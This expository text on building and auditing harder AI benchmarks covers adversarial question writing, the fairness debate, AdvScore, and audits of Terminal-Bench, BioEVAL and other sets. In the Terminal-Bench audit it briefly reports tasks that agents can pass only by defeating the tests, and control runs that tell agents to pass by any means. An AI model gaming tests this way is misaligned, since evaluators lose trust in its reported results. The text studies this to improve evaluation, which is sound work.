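Faulty rewrites are more common when the seed item is hard. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three automatic rewriting methods from 2024 on the MATH problems. For two of them, Auto-Dataset and ITD, about 90% of the reference answers were correct at the two easiest levels, but only 75% to 80% at the two hardest. These methods were meant only to vary the problems. A method that also raises their difficulty would probably make more mistakes.

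If 20% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores about 80%, so the rewriting seems to have added 20 points of difficulty.

To avoid this, *RePro* translates each rewritten problem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and keeps it only if a model can prove the answer. Every reference answer it keeps is therefore correct by this standard. Human auditors checked 2,400 items from *RePro* and the older methods and agreed with the automatic verdicts. The translation is the weak point, because Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the English one. A language model does this check instead, and must rate the two statements as consistent three times in a row.

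The method produced a proved rewrite for only 59% of the MATH problems. It succeeded less often at the higher difficulty levels, so the resulting benchmark contains too many easy problems. Zhou and colleagues used a prover with only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one should cover more problems.

### People or models?

Writing edits with a model costs much less than paying people to write them, but people still do much of the checking. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers, or about $4.20 per question, with three people answering each one. One of the researchers also reviewed 421 questions and 926 edits by hand while developing the prompts. This work produced 44 complete CondaQA bundles and 50 DROP pairs. BenchFill replaces some of the human work with computation. At its maximum settings, each of 12 models answers 128 rewrites 32 times, for a total of about 49,000 answers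 to produce one new question.

Human-written items need checking too, and paying people by the item can encourage them to reuse the same pattern. In MATH², people mainly selected and edited model-written drafts.

None of these studies measured variety properly, but the model-written questions may have been less varied. In the DROP comparison, 96.6% of them had numerical answers, compared with 77% of the human-written ones. Nine of 50 model-written DROP questions also reworded a human question, though some passages already had up to 70 human questions. None of 50 CondaQA questions reworded a human one. *RIDE*'s rewriter was more varied, and over 60% of its edits combined two or more techniques, such as adding a step and changing a condition.

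Much of this evidence is about old or small models:

| Study | What wrote the edits | Models that took the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Five models, the newest from January 2025 |
| *RIDE* | Qwen3-8B (2025), with further training | 2025 models such as GPT-5, and older ones |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-Max (2025) | Small open models of up to 14 billion parameters |
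| Sun and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.7 (2026) | Twelve models of up to 397 billion parameters |
| *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |

Gill and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo wrote easier questions than people did, but that model is more than two years old. Current models may write much harder questions, and the two 2026 studies show that models can lower scores substantially or produce questions of a chosen difficulty. But neither study compared its rewrites with human edits of the same seeds, so we don't yet know whether current models still write easier questions than people.

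## Writing questions against a live model, and the dispute over fairness

In P2NPCBench, a model kept rewriting each problem until four other models failed it. Human annotators had worked in a similar way for years, using what researchers call adversarial data collection. An annotator submits a question, sees at once whether a model answers it correctly, and revises it until the model fails. The method is good at producing questions that the chosen model gets wrong, but critics doubt that those questions test that model fairly or test other models well.

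### Three projects, 2019 to 2021

An influential early example used natural language inference. In this task a model reads a passage and a statement, and decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected three rounds of statements from paid online workers. Each round went as follows:

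1. The worker gets a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect".
2. The worker writes a statement that fits the label.
3. The model labels the statement, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each label.
4. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to about five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
5. If the model is wrong, two other people label the statement, and a third decides if they disagree.
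6. After the round, the researchers train a stronger model on the new data and start again. The test set contains only errors that the checkers confirmed.

One passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which the model labelled correct. Two checkers called it incorrect and one chose "neither".

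The models were BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are tiny by current standards.

| Round | Model to beat | Apparent model errors | Confirmed model errors | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The models became harder to beat, and in the last two rounds the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. Without step 5, many of the "hard" items would have had wrong or debatable labels. An expert still found 3% to 4% of the checked items ambiguous or debatable.

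*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used the same idea for reading comprehension. Its dataset, AdversarialQA, has 36,000 questions, with 12,000 written against each of three models. The answer to every question is a stretch of text in a Wikipedia passage.

| Model to beat | Questions that beat it | Questions another person could answer | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 |
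| BERT | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 |

The human score gives partial credit for overlapping words. It fell as the models got stronger, so the edits that beat a better model also made the questions harder or less clear for people. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects are hard to separate.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public website with four language tasks. For a task on whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, some workers wrote sentences from scratch and others edited a sentence from a real review. Those who edited usually made substantial changes, and their sentences were more varied than the ones written from scratch.

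### Tactics that worked in 2022

Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe their own experience as annotators on Dynabench. They wrote 100 questions against a leading reading-comprehension model of the time, and the site counted 45 as successes. These are the tactics they favoured:

- Ask for a complete answer. When they asked for the "full location" of a television plot, the model answered "South Pacific Ocean" and left out the mysterious island.
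- Change the register, for example by asking as a five-year-old would.
- Ask something that requires understanding the whole paragraph.
- Require common sense, for example about causes and effects.
- Ask about a person or thing that the passage mentions several times.

Questions that asked both "what" and "why" also worked well against the model. It handled dates, names and short phrases, even when the paragraph contained several other names that might have misled it. Replacing words with synonyms rarely made it fail.

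The first tactic adds the least real difficulty, since a person might also say that the story takes place in the South Pacific. The annotators chose it partly because of how Dynabench scored answers. The site counted an answer as correct if enough of its words matched the right answer. When the right answer was "a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*", it accepted the title of the first film. The annotators found ten cases where they had fooled the model but the site had missed it, mostly for this reason, so they began demanding full answers.

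Successful questions took a long time to write and were often worded unnaturally. An annotator working alone needed about 26 minutes for each one, and a pair needed about 46 minutes of combined working time. One question begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". Few people would ever ask that, and its difficulty comes largely from the grammar. Because the study used only three annotators and one model, the list is a set of ideas to try rather than a ranking of what works.

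### A looser screen: LongBench Pro

Some current benchmarks use model failures to choose questions without having annotators write against a live model. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 items in English and Chinese about documents of up to roughly 256,000 tokens. Five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, drafted candidate questions and answers. Annotators checked the answers and reviewed the five models' responses. They counted a draft as challenging if at least one of the five got it wrong, then picked the best draft and edited it lightly if necessary.

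This is a low bar because, if each of the five models has an independent 90% chance of answering a draft correctly, at least one will fail 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. A draft that every model usually gets right can therefore easily count as challenging. CulturALL's screen was stricter, requiring at least two of its three models to fail. The looser rule has the advantage of rejecting only drafts that all five models solve, so no single model's weaknesses determine what stays in.

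Annotators then used answers from five models to look for anything missing from the reference answer, and two people independently verified each item. In a later audit of 300 items, 97.3% of the reference answers were fully correct. Chen and colleagues also compared ways of writing items for 50 documents. Experts rated the quality of items that people and models wrote together at 0.96 out of 1, only slightly above the 0.95 for items that people wrote alone. Items that models wrote alone scored 0.90. Writing together was also faster than people writing alone.

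### Different errors instead of fewer

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to building a benchmark from one model's failures, which they argue are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. Even a good model would score zero on a benchmark made up entirely of its own mistakes.

Suppose model A gets 90% of ordinary questions right and model B gets 80%, and their errors are independent. If a benchmark keeps only the questions A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, so the worse model ranks higher because it makes different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl worry that this rewards developers for making a model different from the one used for screening, for example by avoiding the data that the screening model was trained on, without making it better.

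Their other main concern is coverage. A reading test should include all the skills that reading requires, but a screen removes questions that depend on skills the screening model has already mastered. A later model could lose one of those skills without the benchmark detecting it.

The scores in *Adversarial NLI* show signs of the first problem. The table compares three models that Nie and colleagues trained on the same data, including examples from all three rounds. MNLI tests the same task, but its writers were not trying to beat a model.

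| Model tested | MNLI | Round 1, against BERT | Round 2, against RoBERTa | Round 3, against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa beat BERT by 5 points on MNLI and by 16 on the questions written against BERT. On questions written against RoBERTa, its lead over BERT was less than one point, and XLNet overtook it. Each round had 1,000 to 1,200 items, so some of these gaps could be due to chance, but the pattern is what we would expect if Bowman and Dahl are right.

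Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the problem on a larger scale. They mostly used an automatic filter instead of human writers. The filter trains simple classifiers on a screening model's internal representation of each question, removes the questions these classifiers usually get right, and repeats. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on what was left.

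Filtering with stronger models left questions that were harder for all the models tested. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but after filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also changed depending on which model did the filtering. Nearly every model fell several places when tested on questions it had filtered itself, and none rose.

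Some of this reshuffling is expected, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. Phang and colleagues accept luck as a possible explanation, but luck alone wouldn't make models fall so consistently on their own filtered sets.

The filter also tended to keep questions that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each question in two of the datasets, and they agreed less on the questions that remained after filtering, especially when the filter used stronger models. These questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

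All 18 models are small and date from around 2018 to 2021, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current models. LongBench Pro offers weak evidence that the problem persists. Its "Extreme" items are those that at most one of the five drafting models solved. Claude Sonnet 4, one of those five, scored 47.1 on them, slightly below the 47.4 of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wasn't a drafting model. Claude led by 2.5 to 4.2 points at the other three difficulty levels. The rule for choosing Extreme items would lower the drafting models' scores relative to those of other models, but this is a single comparison with a small gap.

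### What defenders propose

Kiela and colleagues accept that questions may depend too heavily on the model in the loop. They propose using several models with different architectures, each trained from more than one random starting point. A fourth round of *Adversarial NLI* on Dynabench used two architectures for this reason.

The earlier rounds suggest that the different architectures matter more than the repeated training. In rounds 2 and 3, workers faced a randomly chosen copy of RoBERTa on each attempt, so they couldn't exploit the quirks of one copy. RoBERTa still scored only 19% and 20% on the resulting tests, well below the 33% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues conclude that the workers had found weaknesses common to that kind of model.

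Screening questions with a mix of models spreads the disadvantage across those models but doesn't remove it, because a model outside the mix still faces questions that other models failed. Kiela and colleagues concede that they can't account for models that don't exist yet, but they assume that a varied group of good models is a reasonable stand-in. Phang and colleagues add that mixing models wouldn't solve the problem of questions with low human agreement, since every screen they tried favoured those questions.

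The defenders also propose testing models on every past round and on good ordinary benchmarks, not only on the latest questions. This is a better answer to the concern about coverage, because the older tests can reveal whether a new model has lost a skill that earlier ones had. Someone editing an existing benchmark would therefore keep the seed items and report scores on them too.

Part of the disagreement is about what a benchmark is for. Kiela and colleagues care most about the worst case, because people may rely on these systems where failures are serious. Letting people hunt for failures makes sense for that purpose. Bowman and Dahl want to know which model is better at a task overall, and a collection of one model's failures is poor evidence of that. They would accept adversarial contests if organisers ran them alongside ordinary tests and compared how hard it is to find valid questions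 that beat each model.

Their preferred remedy, larger and more carefully checked ordinary benchmarks, is expensive. They estimate that having ten people label each of 500,000 questions would cost over $1 million, even for a simple task. Each adversarial question costs more (about $1 in *Adversarial NLI*, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 in two older datasets), but a benchmark needs fewer questions if most of them are hard.

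### A drop without an edit

Screening can also make an edit look effective when it did nothing. Suppose three models each have a 60% chance of answering any item correctly, independently of one another. They answer 1,000 items once:

| Models that answer correctly | Expected items | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 216 | 0.6³ |
| Two | 432 | 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 |
| One | 288 | 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² |
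| None | 64 | 0.4³ |

The maker calls an item easy if at least two models solve it, as CulturALL did, and sends the 648 easy items to annotators. All three models solved 216 of these items, and exactly two solved the other 432. The models therefore gave 3 × 216 + 2 × 432 = 1,512 correct answers out of 1,944, a score of 78%.

Now suppose the annotators change nothing and the same models answer the 648 items again. Each model still has a 60% chance of answering each item correctly, so the expected score is 60%. That is 18 points below the first score, which was too high because the maker had chosen items on which the models happened to do well. Someone comparing the two scores could wrongly conclude that the annotators had made the items harder.

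The models scored 27% on the other 352 items at first, but would also score 60% on a second run, because these "hard" items were no harder than the easy ones.

Real items differ in difficulty, which usually makes the effect smaller. If the models always solve half of the items and have a 20% chance on each of the rest, the score on the selected items falls only from 97% to 92%. The more consistent a model's answers are, the less luck affects which items the screen selects.

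Writing against a live model adds a similar error to the score on the edited questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, and an annotator rewords it up to ten times without making it harder. If the attempts are independent, the model will fail at least once about 65% of the time. The annotator stops at the first failure and keeps that wording. The recorded score on such questions is 0%, but the model would average 90% on a new run. If the maker also chose the seed questions because the model had solved them, the seed score is too high and the edited score too low, and both errors exaggerate the effect of the edit.

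For AdversarialQA, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each screening model on the same data, changing only its random starting point and the order of the training examples. The original models gave no exactly correct answers to the questions written against them. The retrained ones got between 12% and 19% of the test questions right, so some of the failures were specific to one copy of a model. But most of the difficulty remained, either because the questions were hard or because both copies had the same weakness.

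Before concluding that an edit made a question harder, the benchmark maker needs to run the model again on both the seed question and the edited version. This removes the effect of luck in the first run, but the model can still fail the edited version because the annotator found a weakness specific to that model. Testing models that weren't used for screening, preferably from other developers, checks for this. If their scores fall by a similar amount, the edit has probably added difficulty or introduced a fault that affects all the models. If only the screening models' scores fall, the annotators have mainly learned how to beat those models.

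### AdvScore: hard for models, but not for people

Results from outside models don't show whether people find an item hard. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called AdvScore that uses answers from both people and models. It gives higher scores to items that capable people tend to get right and capable models tend to get wrong.

The calculation applies the two-parameter version of item response theory to people and models together. The score of an item is then

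$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa)$$

It has three components:

- The margin μ is the estimated chance that skilled people answer correctly minus the chance that skilled models do. "Skilled" means above the average of one's own group.
- The discount δ measures how much the estimated chances of success vary among the most skilled people. Its purpose is to lower the score of ambiguous items.
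- The bonus κ rewards items that separate stronger from weaker answerers. It is calculated from the area under the item's information curve, which in this version of the theory equals the item's discrimination *a*, so κ = 1 − *e*⁻ᵃ.

Suppose skilled people are one unit above an item's difficulty and skilled models are one unit below, with *a* = 1. People then have a 73% chance of answering correctly and models have a 27% chance, so μ is 0.46 and κ is 0.63. With a δ of 0.05, AdvScore is 0.46/1.05 × 1.63, or about 0.72. A negative score would mean the item is easier for models than for people.

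Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four datasets, using models from 2020 to 2024, and scored each dataset by averaging over its items. One dataset, AdvQA, is their own set of 182 trivia questions. Experienced trivia writers wrote the questions while watching live feedback from several models, and expert teams then competed against models.

| Dataset | Kind of item | μ | δ | κ | AdvScore |
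|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Trivia | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Claims to check | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | Two-step questions | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

One AdvQA question asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter in "BRICS". People answered "Putin", but GPT-4 answered "Russia". TrickMe's score was the highest with 2020 models but then fell sharply, while FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA's score declined least. All these scores predate current models, which would probably answer the BRICS question correctly.

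The comparison between datasets also depends on who answered the questions. Trivia experts helped set the human level for AdvQA, whereas the Bamboogle answers came from online workers. One person answered "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. Bamboogle might have had a positive score if the trivia experts had answered its questions.

AdvScore is also less informative about single items than it appears. Each person and model has a single ability value, so if skilled people rank above skilled models in a dataset, μ is positive for every item with positive discrimination and can't identify the few questions on which the models did better. The discount is similarly weak at detecting ambiguous items. Their discrimination is usually near zero, which gives every expert about the same estimated chance of success, so there is almost no variation to discount. These items still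 score low, but only because their margin is close to zero.

AdvScore works worst when few people can answer an item. Suppose skilled people are four units below the item's difficulty and skilled models six units below, again with *a* = 1. Their chances of success are 1.8% and 0.2%, and AdvScore is about 0.03. A broken item that nobody can answer would score about the same, so AdvScore couldn't distinguish it from a valid problem at the level of FrontierMath's Tier 4. Recruiting specialists would raise the skill level of the human group, but a handful of them would provide too few answers to estimate the item's difficulty and discrimination reliably.

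## Telling hard tasks from faulty ones: audits of Terminal-Bench and other benchmarks

AdvScore gives broken and valid items about the same score when hardly anyone can solve them, so someone has to examine the items. Terminal-Bench shows what this can uncover, because its makers keep records of each task's drafts, reviews and test runs. The benchmark tests AI agents that work at a computer's command line. Each task has a written instruction, a prepared computer environment, a reference solution, tests that run once the agent stops, and limits on time and memory. A fault in any of these can make every agent fail.

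### Cutting words until the agents fail

In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) draws on experience as a senior reviewer for Terminal-Bench to warn that many task authors start with an instruction that works and remove words until the agents fail. This makes the task less solvable rather than harder, and the task often becomes trivial once someone restores the missing information. Bercovich doesn't say how many tasks had this problem.

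Suppose a task asks an agent to merge two customer lists and keep the newer address where they conflict. If the author cuts the rule about newer addresses, an agent that keeps both addresses follows the instruction but fails the tests. Cutting a warning that the two files use different text encodings is fairer, because the agent can discover that by opening them. Bercovich complains that task authors often have no evidence that anyone could recover the missing detail from what is left.

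Bercovich suggests imagining two experts who each write tests from the instruction alone. If the instruction is complete, any solution that passes one expert's tests should also pass the other's. Without the rule about addresses, the experts would probably write incompatible tests.

Task authors can also lower scores by demanding a fussy output format, halving the time limit or bundling many small jobs. Bercovich accepts bundling only when the task is meant to test whether an agent can coordinate the jobs.

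### What 125 unsolved tasks turned out to be

Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined the production record of Terminal-Bench's third version. The record covers 1,081 proposed changes, 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs, which cost $105,933. Most runs were ordinary attempts by agents. The others were controls that ran the reference solution, submitted an empty solution, or told an agent to pass by any available means.

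No agent had honestly solved 125 of the tasks. The researchers put each of these through a series of questions and stopped at the first "yes":

| Question, in order | Label if yes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reference solution fail? | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Did technical breakdowns cause at least half of the failed attempts? | Limited by infrastructure | 8 |
| Is there firm evidence that an agent can pass by defeating the tests? | Passable only by cheating | 4 |
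| Did the reference solution pass every time someone ran it? | Candidate for real difficulty | 78 |
| None of the above | Unresolved | 21 |

Two of these tasks scored 0% for very different reasons. On one, all 18 attempts crashed before the agent did any substantial work. On the other, the reference solution passed, but agents failed 33 times, and a typical failed attempt produced about 275,000 tokens of output.

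Not all 78 candidates are proven to be hard. For 53 of them, the reference solution had run only once. The questions also don't cover whether the instruction is clear or whether the tests accept other correct solutions. An author who has cut words from an instruction still remembers them, so the author's own solution will pass. Some of the 78 could therefore have the fault that Bercovich describes.

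### Why a low pass rate can't identify the cause

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also studied 555 submissions that the benchmark's reviewers had turned down or closed. A language model read each review discussion once and chose the main reason. These are the average pass rates where agents had attempted the task:

| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Not difficult enough | 0.64 |
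| Poor quality or wrong descriptive data | 0.45 |
| Tests that an agent can cheat | 0.41 |
| Broken or unpredictable | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous or underspecified | 0.17 |
| Tests tied to one solution, or task too hard | 0.10 |

Ambiguous and broken tasks have almost the same pass rate, and tasks that passed review can have a similar one. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 announcement lists eight agents whose scores on the 74 released tasks average about 20%, with a best score of 34.4%. The comparison is rough because those agents and runs differ from the ones in the table. Still, a benchmark maker can't use a pass rate of about 20% to tell whether tasks are unclear, broken or hard.

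Some faults raise scores instead. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 6 of the 66 tasks in version 4.0 accept a corrupted output that should fail. Such tasks can look easy or moderately difficult, so a benchmark maker who checks only the hardest tasks may miss them.

The length of successful runs gives a little more information. Among tasks that at least one agent had solved, the shortest successful run had a median length of 24,829 output tokens for rarely solved tasks and 12,388 for the others. Part of this gap probably arises because a task with many successful runs has more chances of a short one. The measure also doesn't cover the 125 tasks that no agent solved.

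### Faults that survived review

The makers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had reviewed its tasks by hand, checked them with language models and tried to cheat the tests before release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, still found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 16 of these, the instruction and the tests disagreed. For example, one task asked the agent to speed up a database query, but its tests also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instruction hadn't mentioned. Twelve tasks had broken because outside software or web content had changed, and eight had problems with their environment or resource limits. Some tasks had more than one fault.

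The benchmark classed 19 of the 28 as hard. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions, strong agents gained the most, some by more than 10 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs, probably because they could rarely solve the hard tasks even when those worked. The faulty hard tasks had therefore made the gap between strong and weak agents look smaller than it was, although the overall ranking changed little.

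Some of the measured difficulty came from time limits. Two programs for running GPT-5.4 as an agent scored 20 points apart under the standard limit, but the gap disappeared when both had more time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has an eight-hour limit on every task, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

### The hardest and easiest questions in BioEVAL

Faulty questions are also concentrated among the hardest items in ordinary question sets. For the bioengineering benchmark in *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions. They then selected 20 questions that at most three models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly. Experts from 17 research groups received all 40 in mixed order, without the models' results, and voted on those in their own field.

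| | 20 hardest | 20 easiest |
|---|---|---|
| Keep unchanged | 4 | 15 |
| Revise | 14 | 5 |
| Remove | 2 | 0 |
| Share of votes for keeping | 36% of 109 | 78% of 122 |

If the two sets were equally faulty, chance would produce a gap this large about 0.1% of the time. Reviewers cast seven individual votes for "revise or remove" without choosing between the two, all on the hard questions. They often blamed ambiguous wording, superlatives such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer.

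The mixed order kept the reviewers from calling a question faulty just because models had failed it, but they could still have noticed that a question was difficult and judged it more harshly. Ye and colleagues counted a question as needing revision when the reviewers were split, so some of the 14 may be debatable rather than faulty.

Even a perfectly fair review would probably find more faults among the hardest questions. Suppose a share *f* of a benchmark's items are so faulty that a model always misses them, and the model solves a share *p* of the valid items. The share of its failures that come from faulty items is then

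$$\frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)}$$

If 5% of a benchmark's items are faulty, and a model fails all of those but solves half of the valid items, about 10% of its failures are on faulty items. That share rises to 51% for a model that solves 95% of the valid items, and to 84% for one that solves 99%. The better the model, the more likely it is that an item it fails has a wrong reference answer or some other fault. When an annotator makes an item harder until models fail it, the new item therefore needs a more careful check than the seed item.

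The formula leaves out faults that don't stop models from giving the expected answer. Five of the 20 easiest BioEVAL questions also needed revision, although all 21 models had chosen the expected answer.

### Five checks, in order

The question about the time in Waitangi shows what each check can find. Its reference answer, 11.45 p.m., is right for the Waitangi in the Chatham Islands but wrong for the one in the North Island.

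| Check | What it finds in the Waitangi question | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A second person answers without seeing the reference answer | The person thinks of the North Island and answers 11 p.m. | A mistake or assumption that both people share |
| 2. Reviewers list every answer they could defend | They list 11 p.m. and 11.45 p.m. | A reading that none of them knows |
| 3. Someone inspects a "wrong" answer that strong models agree on | The models' 11 p.m. is right for one of the two towns | Faults that make the models' answers scatter, or errors they share with the author |
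| 4. Someone inspects items that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones | With four options, weak models sometimes guess 11.45 p.m., while strong ones choose 11 p.m. | Items that every model fails |
| 5. The maker tests a clarified version | With "in the Chatham Islands" added, strong models answer 11.45 p.m. | A wrong reference answer, which stays wrong in the clearer version |

If the benchmark is small, people can do the first two checks on every item. If it is large, the maker can run the third and fourth checks first to choose which items people read. This will miss most faults in easy items, so someone should also read a random sample.

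The person who answers blind must be able to solve the item. In an earlier generation of Terminal-Bench, the organisers assigned reviewers at random. According to Bercovich, these reviewers were good at tidying tasks, but a task built on a bad idea needs a reviewer who knows the subject. If an expert and an author disagree about whether a missing detail is standard knowledge in the field, Bercovich's rule is that the author must cite an authoritative source for it.

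Language models can help list other readings of an instruction, but they raise false alarms. One model flagged a Terminal-Bench instruction as incomplete because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall. Buchanan and colleagues compared their automated audit with the final list of 28 tasks that the maintainers repaired. Their percentages are consistent with the audit having flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of those 28. If so, it missed eight faulty tasks and flagged 15 that the maintainers did not repair. Its real performance may be worse, since the audit helped produce the list of repairs.

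Evidence on the third check comes from medicine. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 checked medical exam questions and a second reviewer was told to defend the published answer. On 94 questions, all 12 tested models had missed the published answer and at least eight had agreed on the same alternative. An objection to the published answer or wording survived the defence in 59 of these (63%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. Both figures depend on the judgement of Claude Opus 5.5, which may share errors with the models whose answers it was judging. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the flagged questions.

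Checking whether models agree still misses many faulty questions. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026), a review of quality checks, cites a test by Gérard and colleagues on clinical pharmacology questions. Their rule flagged a question when two models gave the same answer and it differed from the reference. The reported rates fit a set of 87 questions, 17 of them faulty, in which the rule flagged six faulty questions and five sound ones and missed the other 11 faulty ones. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports a similar limit for a method based on the probabilities that models give to each option. The method found more faulty items than a random search would, but missed too many to replace a full review.

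For the fourth check, Land and Bikel add a ceiling *d* to the item response formula, along with a floor *c* for guessing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

They fit the curve to each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1, where very strong models should almost always match the reference answer, and once with *d* fixed at 0, where they should almost never match it. If the second curve fits better, the item goes to a reviewer. A language model weighing other models' judgements classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or open to opinion, compared with 3% of the rest.

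The method needs many models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled, but with seven the share fell to 71%. The method also can't assess an item that every model fails, because strong and weak models score the same on it, so those items need the other checks.

The last check, which Bercovich suggests, is to add the disputed fact to the instruction and see whether the difficulty depended on its absence. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing one sentence of information, and Bercovich considers such a task weak even if the omission was fair. That standard may be too strict for a benchmark of obscure knowledge, where the missing sentence is what is being tested, but it makes sense for a benchmark of command-line work.

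If agents still fail after the maker has named the method and added hints, the tests are the next thing to check. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose a more careful version of this procedure, in which the maker adds information one step at a time and keeps everything else the same, but they haven't run it. A higher score doesn't prove that the original task was unclear, since a clarification can also give away the answer.

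### Repairs that add new faults

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) built a set of language-model judges to look for faults in multiple-choice questions. To check for writing flaws, the judges apply 19 rules from educational testing, which cover problems such as vague wording, implausible wrong options and questions with more than one correct answer.

The team applied the rules to samples from 12 benchmarks and tested ten models on the questions. On average, the models correctly answered 75% of the questions with at least two flaws and 83% of the others. Removing the flawed questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first, whereas removing the same number of questions at random typically left it second. The flawed questions may also have been harder for other reasons, so the flaws don't necessarily explain the whole eight-point gap.

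A flagged writing flaw is also much weaker evidence than an expert's verdict that a question is invalid. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, the judges found at least two flaws in over 90% of the questions, and most of those questions must still have a usable answer. The best single judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of decisions, but a judge that never reported a flaw would have agreed on 74%.

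Balepur and colleagues then compared two older benchmarks with three revised versions. One revision, MMLU-Pro, makes MMLU, a broad knowledge test, harder by adding wrong options written by language models. Average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%, but the share of questions flagged for having more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The reference answer is "zero", and a language model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. Even a model that gets the physics right has to guess between the two, so this difficulty is spurious.

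GoldenSwag, a revision of the commonsense test HellaSwag, had the opposite result on this point. The share of questions flagged for having several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, but the share flagged for options that didn't fit the question grammatically rose from 68% to 79%.

Asking a model to fix the flaws isn't enough either. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a Qwen model rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, using a list of each question's flaws. The share with at least two flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw. All these figures come from the same kind of automatic judge, and Moore and Diana point out that no expert confirmed them.

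A repair can also change what a question tests. In a small study by Firoozi and colleagues that Moore and Diana review, GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions. Experts found 17 of the revised questions free of flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content. So after any repair, someone has to check the whole question again, not just the fault that prompted the change.

After a benchmark item is repaired, its old scores may no longer apply. Terminal-Bench uses version numbers to show what must be redone after a change. If an instruction or environment changes, agents must attempt the task again. If only the tests change, the saved work can be regraded. Documentation changes don't affect scores. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, so it required new runs.

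### When few people can solve the item

The first two checks depend on people who understand the question well enough to answer it. Very few people can do this for FrontierMath's Tier 4, and there may be no one who can for future questions. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) call that situation the "post-comprehension regime", where people can no longer write suitable questions reliably, confirm the reference answers or tell a hard question from an ambiguous one.

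Their remedy relies on the fact that checking one alleged error is often much easier than checking a whole solution. Few people could certify a 50-page proof, but many more could check whether a particular counterexample refutes one of its steps. An answer therefore counts as correct if no critic can show a specific error in it. The procedure has these steps:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer.
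2. The other models look for an error in the answer or an ambiguity in the question. If an objection holds up, the question is dropped.
3. Another model answers the question.
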